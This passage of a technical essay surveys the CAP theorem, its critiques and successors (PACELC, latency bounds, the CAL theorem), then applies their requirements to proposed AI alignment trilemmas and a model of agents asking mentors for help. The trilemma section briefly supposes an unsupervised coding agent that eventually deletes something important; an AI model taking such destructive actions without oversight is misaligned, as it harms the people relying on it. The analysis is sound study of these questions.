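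Other services stay close to one extreme. Chubby, a lock service used by Google's internal systems, remains consistent whatever the network does but stops working if more than half of its servers fail. Web caches are close to the other. The talk *a decade of cap* defends the theorem's place in the field but concedes that "most useful and reliable systems give up both C and A". It proposes reading CP as "favoring safety" and AP as "favoring liveness". These labels usefully describe a designer's priorities, but the theorem is about guarantees.

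### Partitions that end

Kleppmann's most technical objection is that Gilbert and Lynch require a node to answer eventually but set no deadline. If every partition ends, a node can wait until it does and then answer correctly, which satisfies the definitions of both consistency and availability. Kleppmann cites a 1995 algorithm by Hagit Attiya, Amotz Bar-Noy and Danny Dolev that works this way on networks where a message gets through if the sender keeps retrying. Theorem 1 therefore holds only if partitions may last forever.

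In an endless partition, however, eventual consistency is impossible too, because a write on one side never reaches the other. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of consistency, since a service that always answers can have either one if all partitions end, and neither if some don't. This undercuts the popular lesson that linearizability conflicts with availability while eventual consistency doesn't. Kleppmann finds a difference by considering only executions where every message eventually arrives, as in Gilbert and Lynch's corollary. In those executions, a service that always answers can be eventually consistent but can't guarantee linearizability. He calls this "arguably not a very interesting or insightful result" and concludes that engineers should stop using CAP to justify designs.

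The popular lesson is correct for services with deadlines, even though the 2002 theorem doesn't prove it. Suppose every request must get an answer within a time $D$. The 2002 proof needs one write followed by one read, so a partition of length $2D$ is enough to produce the contradiction. If the deadline is half a second, a one-second partition is enough. A service can still provide eventual consistency despite such a partition, because nodes can answer from their own copies and exchange the missing writes later.

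Eventual consistency guarantees little by itself. *Safety and Liveness* (2012) classifies it as a liveness property that a system can satisfy trivially, for example by making all copies converge to the number 42 whatever clients wrote. An available service also needs some safety guarantee.

### Failures that CAP leaves out

Stonebraker objected that engineers who planned around partitions were planning for the wrong failure. His first post listed eight kinds of error, and only two were network partitions. If an application writes wrong data to every copy, the operator has to stop the service and restore an earlier state. If a transaction triggers a repeatable bug that crashes the database, it will crash the backup too. If a flood destroys a site before it has forwarded its latest transactions, those transactions are lost, so even eventual consistency fails.

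In *Clarifications On The CAP Theorem And Data-Related Errors*, Stonebraker (2010) wrote that, in his experience, partitions are less frequent than bugs, human errors and shutdowns to change hardware combined. If these other causes stop a service for 500 minutes a year and partitions would add 20, giving up consistency reduces the total from 520 minutes to 500 at best. In exchange, programmers have to cope with inconsistent data all year. He wrote that CAP "encourages engineers to make awful decisions". He also argued for using fewer, faster machines. If each machine has a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance of at least one failure is about 18% with 200 machines and 0.4% with four.

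Stonebraker's argument about frequencies is sound if the frequencies are right, but he gave no data for them and said they depend heavily on the operating environment. He also had a commercial interest. In his first post he disclosed ties to four startups and praised the database VoltDB, and his second post appeared on VoltDB's website.

Stonebraker's claim that designers who give up consistency get nothing in return is too strong. If a few nodes lose contact with the rest, he says, the majority can continue and "only the small portion must block". But the clients of that small portion then lose service they could have kept under a weaker consistency guarantee. Designers may also give up consistency to get faster answers when nothing has failed. Robinson (2010), in *CAP confusion*, agreed with Stonebraker that CAP doesn't capture every fundamental tension, but objected to his account of partition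 tolerance.

Brooker adds duplicated and reordered messages to the list of omissions. These omissions don't affect the proof, because one kind of failure is enough for an impossibility theorem to rule out a guarantee. But engineers deciding where to focus their effort have to know how often each kind occurs.

### Guarantees that survive a partition

Researchers responded to impossibility theorems about unreliable systems in two ways. Some asked how reliable a network must be to make the original task possible. For instance, servers can agree on a value if fewer than half of them crash and the network eventually delivers messages on time for long enough. If at most $f$ servers crash, $f+2$ rounds of messages are long enough. Others weakened the task, as in *k-set agreement*, where servers may settle on up to $k$ different values. Gilbert and Lynch recount the proof that, without time limits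 on messages, k-set agreement is possible exactly when at most $k-1$ servers can crash.

In *Highly Available Transactions* (2013), Bailis and five co-authors asked which transactional guarantees a database can keep while every node continues to answer. Several common ones can be kept. The published version (2014) says that people often misread CAP as a broad result about whether ACID databases can be highly available.

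Under *read committed*, a transaction sees only data from transactions that have finished successfully. A node can ensure this without knowing what other nodes are doing, by answering each read with the newest finished write it has received.

A database that prevents *lost updates*, on the other hand, can't always answer. Suppose two warehouses record sales from a stock of 10 while the network between them is down. Both read 10. One sells 3 and writes 7, and the other sells 2 and writes 8. Whichever write survives, the other sale disappears from the count, which should be 5. To prevent this, one warehouse would have to know about the other's sale, which it can't during a partition. Serializability requires preventing lost updates, so a serializable database can't be available either.

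Some guarantees survive a partition only if a client stays with the same server. *Stickiness and Client-Server Session Guarantees*, a post on Bailis's website, explains this for *read your writes*, the guarantee that clients see their own earlier changes. If a client writes to server $S$, loses contact with it and switches to server $T$ on the other side of the partition, $T$ can't return the new value. A client that can stay with $S$ can still read it. *A Unified, Practical, and Understandable Model of Non-transactional Consistency Levels* (2024) also puts *causal consistency* in this category.

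| Guarantee | What clients can rely on | During a partition |
|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Reads return the latest finished write | Some requests get no answer |
| No lost updates | No change silently erases another | Some requests get no answer |
| Causal consistency | Nobody sees a reply without the message it answers | Available to clients that stay with one server |
| Read your writes | Clients see their own earlier changes | Available to clients that stay with one server |
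| Read committed | Nobody sees unfinished transactions | Available from any working server |
| Eventual consistency | Copies converge once writes stop and messages arrive | Available from any working server |

Bailis and his co-authors also measured a benefit when the network is intact. Over long distances, their transactions often performed 100 to 1,000 times better because nodes didn't have to wait for one another.

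This research is still active. *Mechanizing Transactional Anomalous Patterns for Weak Isolation Levels* (2026) formalizes the forbidden patterns that the tool Plume looks for when checking whether a database keeps such guarantees. In *Complete CALM*, Hellerstein (2026) found an error in the extended version of *Highly Available Transactions*, whose algorithm for read committed gives each transaction a timestamp at the start. A transaction can then read a value with a later timestamp than its own and overwrite it, but the database will place the new value before the old one. The fix is to choose the timestamp at the end of the transaction and make it later than the timestamps of all the values the transaction has read.

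### Programs that need no coordination

The list of guarantees doesn't tell a programmer whether a particular program needs nodes to wait for one another. The CALM theorem answers that question. It began as a conjecture that a program can be consistent without coordination exactly when it is *monotone*, meaning that new input can add to its earlier output but never contradict it. Write $i \preceq j$ if $j$ contains all of the input $i$ and perhaps more, and use the same sign for an output that keeps everything an earlier output said. A program that computes $f$ is monotone if

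$$i \preceq j \;\Longrightarrow\; f(i) \preceq f(j).$$

Tom Ameloot and colleagues proved the conjecture for a particular database query language, and Hellerstein extended it to any specification of permitted inputs and outputs.

Hellerstein's example is an election with three voters and two candidates, $a$ and $b$. Any node that has received two votes for $a$ can announce that $a$ has won, because the third ballot can't change the result. A node that has received one vote for each can safely report that there is no winner yet, since a later announcement only adds to that report. But it can't declare "no winner" as the final result without closing the polls. Such a declaration is a *commitment*, an irrevocable decision that rules out outcomes the specification still allowed. If a commitment could conflict with one made by another node, the nodes must coordinate.

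Hellerstein derives a "Complete CAP" theorem from the same idea. A specification avoids the trade-off exactly when any answers that separated nodes may give can be combined into one permitted answer once all the input is known. The read/write object in the 2002 proof does not meet this condition, because no linearizable history contains both the confirmed write and the later read that returns the old value.

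The test is strict about availability, because each node must be able to give *every* answer that the specification permits. Suppose servers must all choose the same number, either 0 or 1. This specification fails the test because one server may choose 0 and another 1. But the servers would never conflict if they all always chose 0. So when a specification fails the test, the designer may only need to narrow it.

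### A shopping cart and a bank balance

A designer doesn't have to make one choice for a whole service. Suppose a customer's cart contains a lamp when the network splits. The customer adds a book on a phone that reaches one server and removes the lamp on a laptop that reaches another. Each server can accept its change. If they later merge the carts by keeping every item found in either one, the lamp comes back. Amazon's cart had this flaw. To avoid it, each server can store one list of items ever added and another of items removed. Both lists only grow, so the servers can merge them in any order. After the merge, the first list contains the lamp and the book, and the second contains the lamp. The cart contains the items on the first list that aren't on the second, which is just the book.

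Even with this repair, the cart a customer sees isn't monotone. The phone may show the lamp until the laptop's removal reaches it. This does little harm while the customer is shopping, but at checkout the shop charges a card, and it can't silently correct that charge later. Gilbert and Lynch therefore suggest high availability for the cart and strong consistency for billing. If the network is down, the shop can also accept the order, tell the customer, and charge the card after the connection recovers.

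A bank's cash machines don't put consistency first for every operation. The bank's rule is that a balance must not fall below zero. Deposits can't break this rule, so a machine can always accept them. Checking the balance can't break it either, though the figure may be out of date. But withdrawals can break it. If an account holds $100 and two machines that can't communicate each pay out $80, each acts correctly on its own information, and the balance ends at −$60.

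The bank could refuse all withdrawals during a partition, but it would lose revenue. Banks instead let a disconnected machine pay out up to a limit, perhaps $200, and charge an overdraft fee if the balance turns out to be negative. With $m$ disconnected machines and a limit of $k$ each, an account that starts at $B$ can't fall below $B-mk$. The $100 account with two machines could reach −$300. A stricter design would divide the balance in advance and let each machine pay out at most $50. The account could then never go negative, but a machine would refuse a customer who asked for $80 even if the account still held $100.

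To choose in this way, a designer has to list every rule the data must obey and check which operations could break it. A consistent system removes much of this work, because it tends to preserve even the rules that nobody wrote down. A designer who chooses availability has to find them all, and an overlooked rule may be broken only during a partition, when testing is hardest.

### Spanner and "effectively CA"

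Google's database Spanner operates across the world and provides strong consistency for all transactions. *Spanner, TrueTime and the CAP Theorem* (2017) acknowledges that people generally think CAP prevents such a system from also being highly available. Brewer, by then a vice president at Google, argued in the paper that Spanner can justify the label "effectively CA".

The argument depends on the word "effectively". Spanner doesn't offer 100% availability, and Brewer says it never will. Because Spanner keeps consistency, a partition can leave some requests unanswered, so it is not available by the 2002 definition. Brewer claims that failures are so rare, at most about one in 100,000, that customers can ignore them. Measured in time, that would be about five minutes a year.

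Spanner also relies on TrueTime, a system of closely synchronized clocks, to help it return consistent reads and snapshots of the data. These clocks don't exempt Spanner from CAP, because Gilbert and Lynch's second theorem already covers nodes with clocks.

The real test of the label that Brewer proposes is whether customers who want their own services to be highly available write code to handle Spanner's outages. This measures their confidence in Spanner rather than what it does during a partition. A customer who skips that code is making the same bet as a designer who chooses CA inside a data center, though with better odds. Brewer says he is biased, as a Google employee who likes the system, and adds that he didn't help build it.

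### The theorem and the slogan in use

The theorem helped designers by ending the search for an algorithm that keeps every node answering and every answer current on a network that can split. It also gave researchers a reason to find out exactly what is possible on such a network. Kleppmann, who wants to retire CAP, credits it with encouraging people to explore systems with weak consistency.

The "pick two of three" slogan led some designers to give up more than the theorem requires. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the usual mistake as picking availability and concluding that "consistency has to go". The theorem does not justify returning outdated data while the network is working, and it never justifies dropping read committed isolation. It is hard to tell how many databases were affected by this mistake, because the evidence comes mainly from critics and some designers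 weakened consistency for speed.

The slogan remains common in teaching material. *Spanner, TrueTime, and the CAP Theorem*, a page from a commercial Educative course, teaches that only two of the three properties can coexist. *CAP Theorem Simulator* tells users to "choose any two", then correctly explains that a write during a partition forces a choice between inconsistency and refusal. Hellerstein observes that "the folklore outgrew the proofs" and responds with a more general theorem. Brooker would prefer teachers to start with another trade-off, such as how many copies of the data to store, and where, before confirming a write. Storing more copies makes data safer but slows each write, and engineers must make that choice even when the network never partitions.

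## PACELC and trade-offs measured by degree

Partitions are rare, but a database that waits for distant copies before confirming a write is slower on every write. Daniel Abadi, a database researcher then at Yale, thought this delay had influenced modern databases at least as much as CAP had. In a 2010 post on his blog, DBMS Musings, he objected that CAP made people believe NoSQL systems gave up consistency to stay available. He proposed a longer acronym, PACELC (pronounced "pass-elk"). If there is a partition (P), a system trades availability (A) against consistency (C); else (E), it trades latency (L), the time a user waits for a response, against consistency (C).

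### Why copies cost time when nothing has failed

Abadi (2012) gave the full argument in *Consistency Tradeoffs in Modern Distributed Database System Design*. A service that must survive the loss of a data center has to store a second copy of its data somewhere else before anything goes wrong. The mere possibility of failure therefore forces it to keep copies, and it has to update them in one of three ways:

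- It can send each update to all copies at once. Two updates from different clients may then reach the copies in different orders, and the copies will disagree. To prevent this, the nodes have to settle on an order first, which takes extra messages.
- It can send each update to a master node, which passes it on. If the master waits until every copy has the update, the slowest copy sets the pace. If it doesn't wait, either all reads must go to the master, which may be on another continent, or nearby copies will answer some reads with old data.
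- It can send each update to whichever node is convenient. The choice between waiting and old data remains, and the system must also reconcile updates that two nodes accepted at the same time.

Many databases compromise by using quorums. A write waits for $W$ of the $N$ copies, and a read checks $R$ of them. If $R+W>N$, every read checks at least one copy that has the latest finished write. With three copies, $W=2$ and $R=2$ is enough. Setting both to 1 is faster, but a read may miss the latest write. Abadi cites an experiment on the database Cassandra in which quorum reads could take at least four times as long as reads from a single copy. He also cites evidence that a delay of just 100 milliseconds can make a customer much less likely to stay on a website.

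### Databases that CAP could not tell apart

PACELC has two questions with two answers each, so it sorts databases into four classes. Abadi classified well-known systems by their original default settings, many of which users could change.

| Class | Gives up during a partition | Gives up otherwise | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA/EL | Consistency | Consistency | Dynamo, Cassandra, Riak |
| PA/EC | Consistency | Low latency | MongoDB |
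| PC/EL | Availability | Consistency | PNUTS |
| PC/EC | Availability | Low latency | VoltDB, Megastore, BigTable, HBase |

PNUTS, a database built by Yahoo, is the most informative case. Each item of data has a master node. Updates go to the master first and reach the other copies later. Any copy may answer a read, so users can get old data even when the network is working. If a partition cuts the master off from most of the system, PNUTS refuses updates to the item.

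Under CAP, PNUTS and VoltDB are both CP, because both put consistency before availability during a partition. But VoltDB maintains full consistency at all times, while PNUTS may return outdated values at any time. CAP can't explain why Yahoo's engineers accepted outdated values in PNUTS, since doing so didn't let it accept updates during partitions. Abadi concludes that they did it for speed.

PACELC's labels are easy to misread. Abadi labels PNUTS "PC/EL", where PC means only that consistency doesn't fall below its usual level during a partition, not that the system becomes more consistent. He classifies MongoDB as PA because a partition causes it more trouble with consistency than with availability, even though it is unavailable by the 2002 definition. Brooker (2014) considered PACELC when he was looking for a replacement for CAP that was "equally snappy, with fewer subtle edges", but PACELC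 has several subtle edges of its own.

PACELC began as informally as CAP did. The blog version, as quoted in DBMS2's *Daniel Abadi on NoSQL design tradeoffs* (2010), opens with "To me, CAP should really be PACELC" and then asks how a system makes each trade, which is a question and so can't be proved or refuted. The 2012 article gives reasons, but its terms remain loose. Abadi first counts a system as unavailable if it takes longer than a typical timeout, such as a few seconds, and later drops the distinction between unavailable and slow. He lists ways to update copies and shows that each has a drawback, but he doesn't give a minimum size for the drawback that holds for every possible design.

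### The smallest possible delay

Sandberg and Lipton had proved such a minimum long before, in *PRAM* (1988), for memories that several processors share and that stay consistent. *PRAM* also proposed a shared memory that is faster and cheaper because it can become inconsistent. Attiya and Welch later made the minimum precise in *Sequential Consistency versus Linearizability*.

The limit applies to *sequential consistency*, which requires all operations to fit into one order that preserves the order in which each node issued its own operations. Linearizability also requires that order to agree with real time across nodes. Suppose a manager changes a price and then phones a colleague, who looks up the price at another node. Under sequential consistency the colleague may still see the old price, but linearizability forbids this.

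Let $r$ and $w$ be the longest times that a read and a write can take, and let $d$ be the longest time a message can take. Then

$$r+w\ge d.$$

For the proof, suppose two values $x$ and $y$ start at 0. Node $p$ writes 1 to $x$ and then reads $y$. At the same time, node $q$ writes 1 to $y$ and then reads $x$. If a write and a read together take less than $d$, both nodes can finish before any message arrives, so both reads return 0. But in any single ordering of the four operations that keeps each node's write before its read, the last operation is a read that comes after both writes, so it should have returned 1.

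No better bound is possible if clocks are perfectly synchronized and every message takes exactly $d$. Attiya and Welch give an algorithm in which a node sends each new value to the others, waits for $d$, updates its own copy and confirms the write. All copies change at the same instant, so every node can answer reads from its own copy without waiting. In a second algorithm, writes return at once and reads wait for $d$. Both algorithms are linearizable, so under these conditions linearizability requires no more waiting than sequential consistency.

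The two conditions allow different response times when clocks are imperfect. Suppose clocks run at the right speed but may show different times, and a message takes anywhere from $d-u$ to $d$, where $u$ is the uncertainty in the delay. Attiya and Welch prove that a linearizable system then needs at least $u/4$ for its slowest reads and $u/2$ for its slowest writes. A sequentially consistent system can still make either reads or writes instant, while the other kind takes at most $2d$.

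Attiya and Welch prove the bound on writes by *shifting* events in time. Suppose every write takes less than $u/2$. Node $p$ writes 1 at time 0, node $q$ writes 2 at time $u/2$, and node $s$ reads at time $u$. The first write ends before the second begins, so $s$ must return 2. In a second run, everything at $p$, including its clock, is shifted $u/2$ later, and everything at $q$ is shifted $u/2$ earlier. They choose the delays in the first run so that all the delays in the second are still between $d-u$ and $d$. Each node receives the same messages at the same readings of its own clock, so it behaves the same way, and $s$ again returns 2. But in the second run $q$ wrote before $p$, so $s$ should have returned 1.

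This is an indistinguishability argument like the one behind CAP, but it uses uncertain timing instead of lost messages. In a 2015 post about the paper, Kleppmann called CAP "a pretty boring theorem" and this theorem "vastly more interesting". The argument needs three nodes, two that write and one that reads. The bound on reads needs two readers and a separate writer. According to Kleppmann, Marios Mavronicolas and Dan Roth later raised the bound on reads to $u/2$.

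### Two replicas 130 milliseconds apart

Suppose a shop keeps one copy of its prices in each of two cities, and a message between them takes 130 milliseconds. The first column below assumes perfect clocks and a constant delay. The second assumes a third copy, imperfect clocks, and delays that vary from 90 to 130 milliseconds, so $u$ is 40 milliseconds.

| Consistency condition | Two copies, perfect clocks | Three copies, imperfect clocks |
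|---|---|---|
| Linearizability | Read and write times add up to 130 ms | They add up to at least 130 ms, and neither is below 20 ms |
| Sequential consistency | Read and write times add up to 130 ms | They add up to at least 130 ms, but either can be 0 |
| Causal consistency | Both can be 0 | Both can be 0 |

With two copies and perfect clocks, the shop can divide the 130 milliseconds between reads and writes however it likes. If customers look up prices 1,000 times for every change, instant reads and slow writes give an average wait of 0.13 milliseconds per operation, while instant writes and slow reads give almost 130. To split the wait evenly, the shop can have each update take effect at both copies 130 milliseconds after it was sent, confirm a write after 65, and make a read wait 65 before it looks at the local copy. A read that starts after a write has been confirmed then always finds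 the new value.

Under causal consistency, nobody waits for the network, but a customer in one city may still see the old price after someone in the other city has changed it.

### Golab's proof of PACELC

In the 2002 model, nodes have no clocks and may take arbitrarily long to act, so there is no longest read or write to put into $r+w\ge d$. Golab solved this in *Proving PACELC* (2018) by proving the inequality for individual runs of a system. He assumed that nodes never fail and that messages from one node to another arrive in order, if they arrive. He used a condition slightly weaker than linearizability, under which a read returns the value of either the last finished write or a write that overlaps the read. The weaker condition makes the result stronger, because the result then rules out more systems.

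His theorem applies to any algorithm that is consistent in every run. Suppose a run has one write of a new value and one read at a different node, and the two operations overlap and both finish. If every message takes at least $d$, the read and write times add up to at least $d$. The proof has two cases.

1. The read returns the new value. The reader must have learned of the write through a message, or a chain of messages, sent after the write began and received before the read ended. At least $d$ therefore passes from the start of the write to the end of the read. Since the operations overlap, that interval is no longer than their two durations added together.
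2. The read returns the old value. Some message must have gone the other way, from the reader to the writer. Otherwise, neither node could distinguish this run from one where the read began after the write had finished, and there the old value would be wrong. So at least $d$ passes from the start of the read to the end of the write.

Here $d$ is the shortest message delay, but in Attiya and Welch's theorem it is the longest. If messages take between 90 and 130 milliseconds, Golab's bound implies that every overlapping pair takes at least 90 milliseconds, while Attiya and Welch's implies that some reads and writes take a combined total of at least 130 milliseconds.

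Golab then derives CAP from the inequality. Suppose a system always answers and is always consistent, even if the network loses every message. A client writes a new value at one node, and another client immediately reads it at a second node. Both get answers after some finite time, say three seconds in total, and the read returns the new value. The nodes can't distinguish a lost message from one that is still on its way, so they would behave identically if every message took four seconds. Once the example is changed slightly so that the two operations overlap, it contradicts the inequality, because the three-second total is less than the four-second message delay.

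Golab treats PACELC as the combination of the two results. CAP covers the case where messages can be lost. If all messages arrive, no consistent system can guarantee that reads and writes both take less than half the shortest message delay. For the two cities, that is 65 milliseconds.

Real systems have higher latency than the minimum. Databases such as Dynamo can't rely on precise timing where machines and links fail, so they wait for other nodes to acknowledge a message. Golab calculates that this at least doubles the bound. If a write must reach every copy so that a read can use any one of them, the write takes a full round trip, which is 260 milliseconds between the two cities.

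The theorem leaves out part of what PACELC was meant to describe. Golab's model classifies a system as either consistent or inconsistent, so a service that returns prices one second old is in the same class as one that returns last year's prices. The theorem shows how much delay full consistency requires, but not how much time a designer would save by accepting slightly old data.

### Delay sensitivity

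After criticizing CAP, Kleppmann offers what he calls a first draft of a replacement. He defines availability as a measurement of the running service, the percentage of requests that succeed within a stated time. He analyzes the design by how the time an operation takes depends on the network delay $d$. An operation is *delay-sensitive* if it has to wait for the network, written $O(d)$, and *delay-independent* if it doesn't, written $O(1)$.

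Under linearizability, network delay affects how long both reads and writes take. Under sequential consistency, it affects only one of the two, and the designer can choose which. Causal consistency, if copies also converge, is the strongest condition under which no operation has to wait for the network.

This scheme treats a partition as a delay. If nodes keep resending lost messages, a ten-minute partition delays them by up to ten minutes. Suppose a service must answer within 500 milliseconds and each operation needs one round trip. If the one-way delay is 130 milliseconds, an operation takes 260 and succeeds. If congestion raises the delay to 300, it takes 600 and fails, even without a partition. A delay-independent operation succeeds in both cases. Kleppmann's example is a calendar app on a phone, which should still work in a tunnel.

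The relevant $d$ depends on the algorithm. If an operation waits for a majority of copies, a partition that isolates a minority doesn't slow down clients on the majority side. If it waits for a master, only the delay between the client and the master matters.

The result for linearizability depends on Kleppmann's assumptions that clocks are unsynchronized and delays are unbounded. Attiya and Welch's algorithm makes linearizable reads instant when clocks are synchronized and delays are constant. The notation also hides constant factors, so an operation that takes 130 milliseconds looks the same as one that takes 260. The scheme is better suited to predicting which operations will stall when the network degrades badly than to comparing two designs under normal conditions.

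### The CAL theorem

Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, turned inconsistency itself into a number. They call their result the CAL theorem, for consistency, availability and latency. It applies to systems in which every request gets a timestamp from the clock of the node where it arrives, and every node handles events in timestamp order. The formula for node $i$ is

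$$\bar A_i=\max\Big(O_i,\;\max_{j}\big(\mathcal L_{ij}-\bar C_{ij}\big)\Big),$$

where $j$ ranges over all the nodes and every quantity is a length of time:

- $\bar A_i$ is the *unavailability* of node $i$, the longest time between the arrival of a read request and the moment the node processes it.
- $\bar C_{ij}$ is the *inconsistency* from $j$ to $i$, the largest amount by which node $i$ dates an update from $j$ later than $j$ did. If it is 20 milliseconds, $i$ works with a picture of $j$'s data that is 20 milliseconds old.
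- $\mathcal L_{ij}$ is the *apparent latency*, the longest time between the arrival of a write request at $j$, by $j$'s clock, and the arrival of the update at $i$, by $i$'s clock. It includes computing time, network delay, the difference between the two clocks, and any time $j$ held the write back.
- $O_i$ is the *processing offset*, the longest time that $i$ holds back a write from its own users to make sure it has handled everything with an earlier timestamp.

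The formula follows from how long a node must wait before answering a read. Suppose a read with timestamp $t$ arrives at node $i$. Node $j$ may also have accepted a write at $t$, and news of it can arrive as late as $t+\mathcal L_{ij}$, so for full consistency $i$ has to wait until then. If the designer allows $i$ to lag behind $j$ by $\bar C_{ij}$, the read needs only the writes that $j$ accepted up to $t-\bar C_{ij}$. These arrive by $t-\bar C_{ij}+\mathcal L_{ij}$, so the wait shrinks by $\bar C_{ij}$. CAP is the extreme case of an endless partition, where $\mathcal L_{ij}$ is infinite and so either the unavailability or the inconsistency must be infinite as well.

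Suppose the shop changes prices only in the first city and customers read them in the second. Ignore clock error and computing time, and assume that no node holds back writes, so both processing offsets are zero. The formula for the second city becomes

$$\bar A=\max(0,\;130-\bar C).$$

If prices must be up to date, a read waits 130 milliseconds. If they may be 50 milliseconds old, it waits 80, and if they may be 130 milliseconds old, it doesn't wait at all. During a ten-minute partition, the shop can make some customers wait up to about ten minutes, show prices up to about ten minutes old, or combine the two.

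If both cities change prices, the offsets are no longer zero. *Consistency vs. Availability in Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Lee, Akella and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule for computing them, under which a node handles a request only after it has received every earlier update from the others. Each city then waits for the other, and the equations have a finite solution only if the two permitted inconsistencies add up to at least 260 milliseconds. The algorithm of Attiya and Welch avoids this because a node sends out a new price without waiting to hear from the other city. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is conservative, and show that a designer who knows which inputs can affect which outputs can do better.

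The CAL theorem comes close to Fox and Brewer's weak principle because it defines a measure of each property and a formula connecting them. But it covers a narrower class of algorithms than $r+w\ge d$, which holds for every algorithm, including ones that don't use timestamps. Lee and colleagues reply that any method of ordering updates in effect assigns them times. Zero inconsistency in their sense is also weaker than linearizability if clocks disagree, because the timestamps give a single order that may differ from the real one. If the first city's clock is five milliseconds fast, a read in the second city two milliseconds after a write in the first gets an earlier timestamp than the write, so returning the old price counts as correct.

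### Reading a cost from the formula

Lee and colleagues study machines that have to act on time. At an intersection where self-driving cars agree by radio on who goes first, a car that lacks current information should wait, so the designer sets the inconsistency to zero and accepts any delay. A brake pedal should work immediately, even if the car's vision system hasn't finished analyzing the last image, so the designer fixes the response time and accepts old data.

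A designer can also work backward from the response time to the network. In one of their examples, a sensor sends readings to a processor, which sends commands to a motor. The processor and the motor may each use data up to 10 milliseconds old. Suppose the first link takes 12 milliseconds, including computation and clock error, and the second takes 7. The processor then has to wait 2 milliseconds, but the motor can act at once, because the two links together take 19 milliseconds and the combined allowance is 20. If the processor moves to a remote data center and each link takes 40 milliseconds, the motor has to wait 60. *Maxwait*, a 2026 paper on coordinating such systems, restates the theorem, which suggests that engineers in this field still find it useful.

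A system can check these quantities while it runs, but it can't check whether a server will "eventually" answer. Because messages carry timestamps, a node can compute each message's apparent latency on arrival, and the system can run emergency code when a limit is exceeded.

Numbers also help explain apparent counterexamples to the claim that consistency adds delay. Abadi discusses a study by Hiroshi Wada and colleagues, who found that consistent reads from Amazon's SimpleDB took hardly longer than ordinary ones. They ran the test within one region, where messages travel quickly. If a message takes one millisecond, $r+w\ge d$ requires only one millisecond of waiting, which users won't notice. The informal rule doesn't predict how large the delay should be, so it is hard to say what would count against it.

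All this depends on choosing a measure that matches what users care about. In an earlier attempt to quantify CAP, Yu and Vahdat measured availability as the fraction of requests served and inconsistency as the fraction of writes out of order. Lee and colleagues report that computing one from the other is NP-hard under these definitions. Their own formula is simple because every quantity in it is a time, but the age of data is a poor guide to how wrong it is. An hour-old price can still be correct, while a bank balance half a second old may be off by $1,000, so for disconnected cash machines it is more useful to measure inconsistency in dollars.

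## The terms an alignment trilemma has to define

The CAP case yields a list of what a trade-off claim must supply before anyone can prove it or design by it:

- A system class. CAP covers every algorithm for a read/write object.
- An environment. CAP needs a network that can lose messages. On a network that loses none, the conflict disappears.
- Properties that a tester can check. A log of reads and writes, for example, can reveal a violation of linearizability.
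- An order of quantifiers. In CAP, each algorithm fails in some execution, and different algorithms may fail in different ones.
- A useful system for each pair of properties, not a degenerate one such as a server that ignores all requests.
- A measure of degree. The bound $r+w\ge d$ tells a designer how many milliseconds consistency costs.

A proof can do without useful pairs and a measure of degree, but a designer can't.

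### Four trilemmas as their proponents state them

In its fuller form, the trilemma is that an AI system can excel fully at two of generality, agency and alignment only by compromising on the third. "Excel" and "compromise" are matters of degree, but the trilemma's proponents give no scale for measuring them. They name useful systems that are general and aligned, and others that are agentic and aligned, but for systems that are general and agentic they describe only a future danger.

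Under another trilemma, which openly copies CAP, an agent such as a coding assistant cannot be autonomous, reliable and creative all at once. An autonomous agent works without outside checks by people or software. A reliable agent's probability of ever failing stays below some fixed bound less than 1, however long it runs. A creative agent handles open-ended tasks that nobody could list in advance. For example, a script is autonomous and reliable, an assistant that asks for approval before each command is reliable and creative, and an unsupervised agent that sooner or later deletes something important is autonomous and creative.

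Raheja and Pochhi (2025), in *The Alignment Trilemma*, split misalignment into direct alignment, capability preservation and meta-alignment. According to their abstract, conflicts in optimizing the three "can trigger cycles of drift", which is a claim about some systems, not all. They also propose an Alignment Performance Score for overall quality across the three components. A combined score measures degree, but it can hide the conflict. If it were a plain average, a system with scores of 90, 90 and 30 would get the same score as one with 70 on all three.

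Ulurmak and Kurban, who audited ten models, define their three terms most carefully. Optimization effectiveness means that a method measurably improves its stated proxy. Fidelity means that evidence supports the proxy as a valid stand-in for the target, for a given population and context. Robust generalization means that the improvement persists under shifts, attacks and conditions that the researchers named beforehand. CAP inspired only the trilemma's three-part vocabulary. Ulurmak and Kurban drew partly on a bound proposed by Gaikwad, but they call their trilemma "an engineering checklist" and say that a method can improve all three properties at once.

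The table goes by the proponents' own summaries.

| Requirement | General, agentic, aligned | Autonomous, reliable, creative | Raheja and Pochhi | Ulurmak and Kurban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System class | AI systems, perhaps only current ones | Agents with some chance of error on every task | Contemporary alignment methods | Any training or evaluation method |
| Environment | Not stated | Open-ended tasks | People and AI adapting to each other | Shifts and attacks that each study names |
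| Testable properties | No | Reliability only | A combined score | Yes, once a study names its proxy and target |
| Quantifiers | No system has all three | No agent has all three | Some systems drift | None, since they claim no impossibility |
| Useful pairs | Two of three | All three, by example | None in the abstract | Not needed |
| Measure of degree | None | Probability of failure | Alignment Performance Score | Left to each study |

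The best-defined trilemma is also the one whose proponents claim the least.

### Autonomy, reliability and creativity in a formal model

The argument for the trilemma about agents assumes that an agent has an error probability $\varepsilon>0$ on any task. If $\varepsilon$ is fixed and the tasks are independent, the chance of no failure in $n$ tasks is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An agent that errs once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 of them and less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000. But the same calculation applies to a narrow script with that error rate, and to a supervised agent. A reviewer who misses one error in a hundred lowers the rate to one in 100,000, but the chance of no failure still drops below 1% after 500,000 tasks. Under this assumption nothing is reliable, so the two pairs that include reliability are also impossible.

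Suppose instead that the error probability is positive on every task but has no fixed minimum. An agent that learns might err on its $k$-th task with probability $1/(k+1)^2$. Its chance of never failing is then

$$\prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1-\frac{1}{(k+1)^2}\right)=\frac12 .$$

Saying that every task has a positive error probability is therefore much weaker than saying that the error probability is at least some fixed positive amount on every task. The trilemma needs the stronger statement, and its proponents would have to derive it from creativity.

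Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved theorems about nearly the same conflict. In their model, an agent receives $T$ inputs one at a time, and for each it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least the action the mentor would take. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm). The product of the probabilities for the actions taken is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe on all $T$ inputs. The agent never observes these probabilities, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened.

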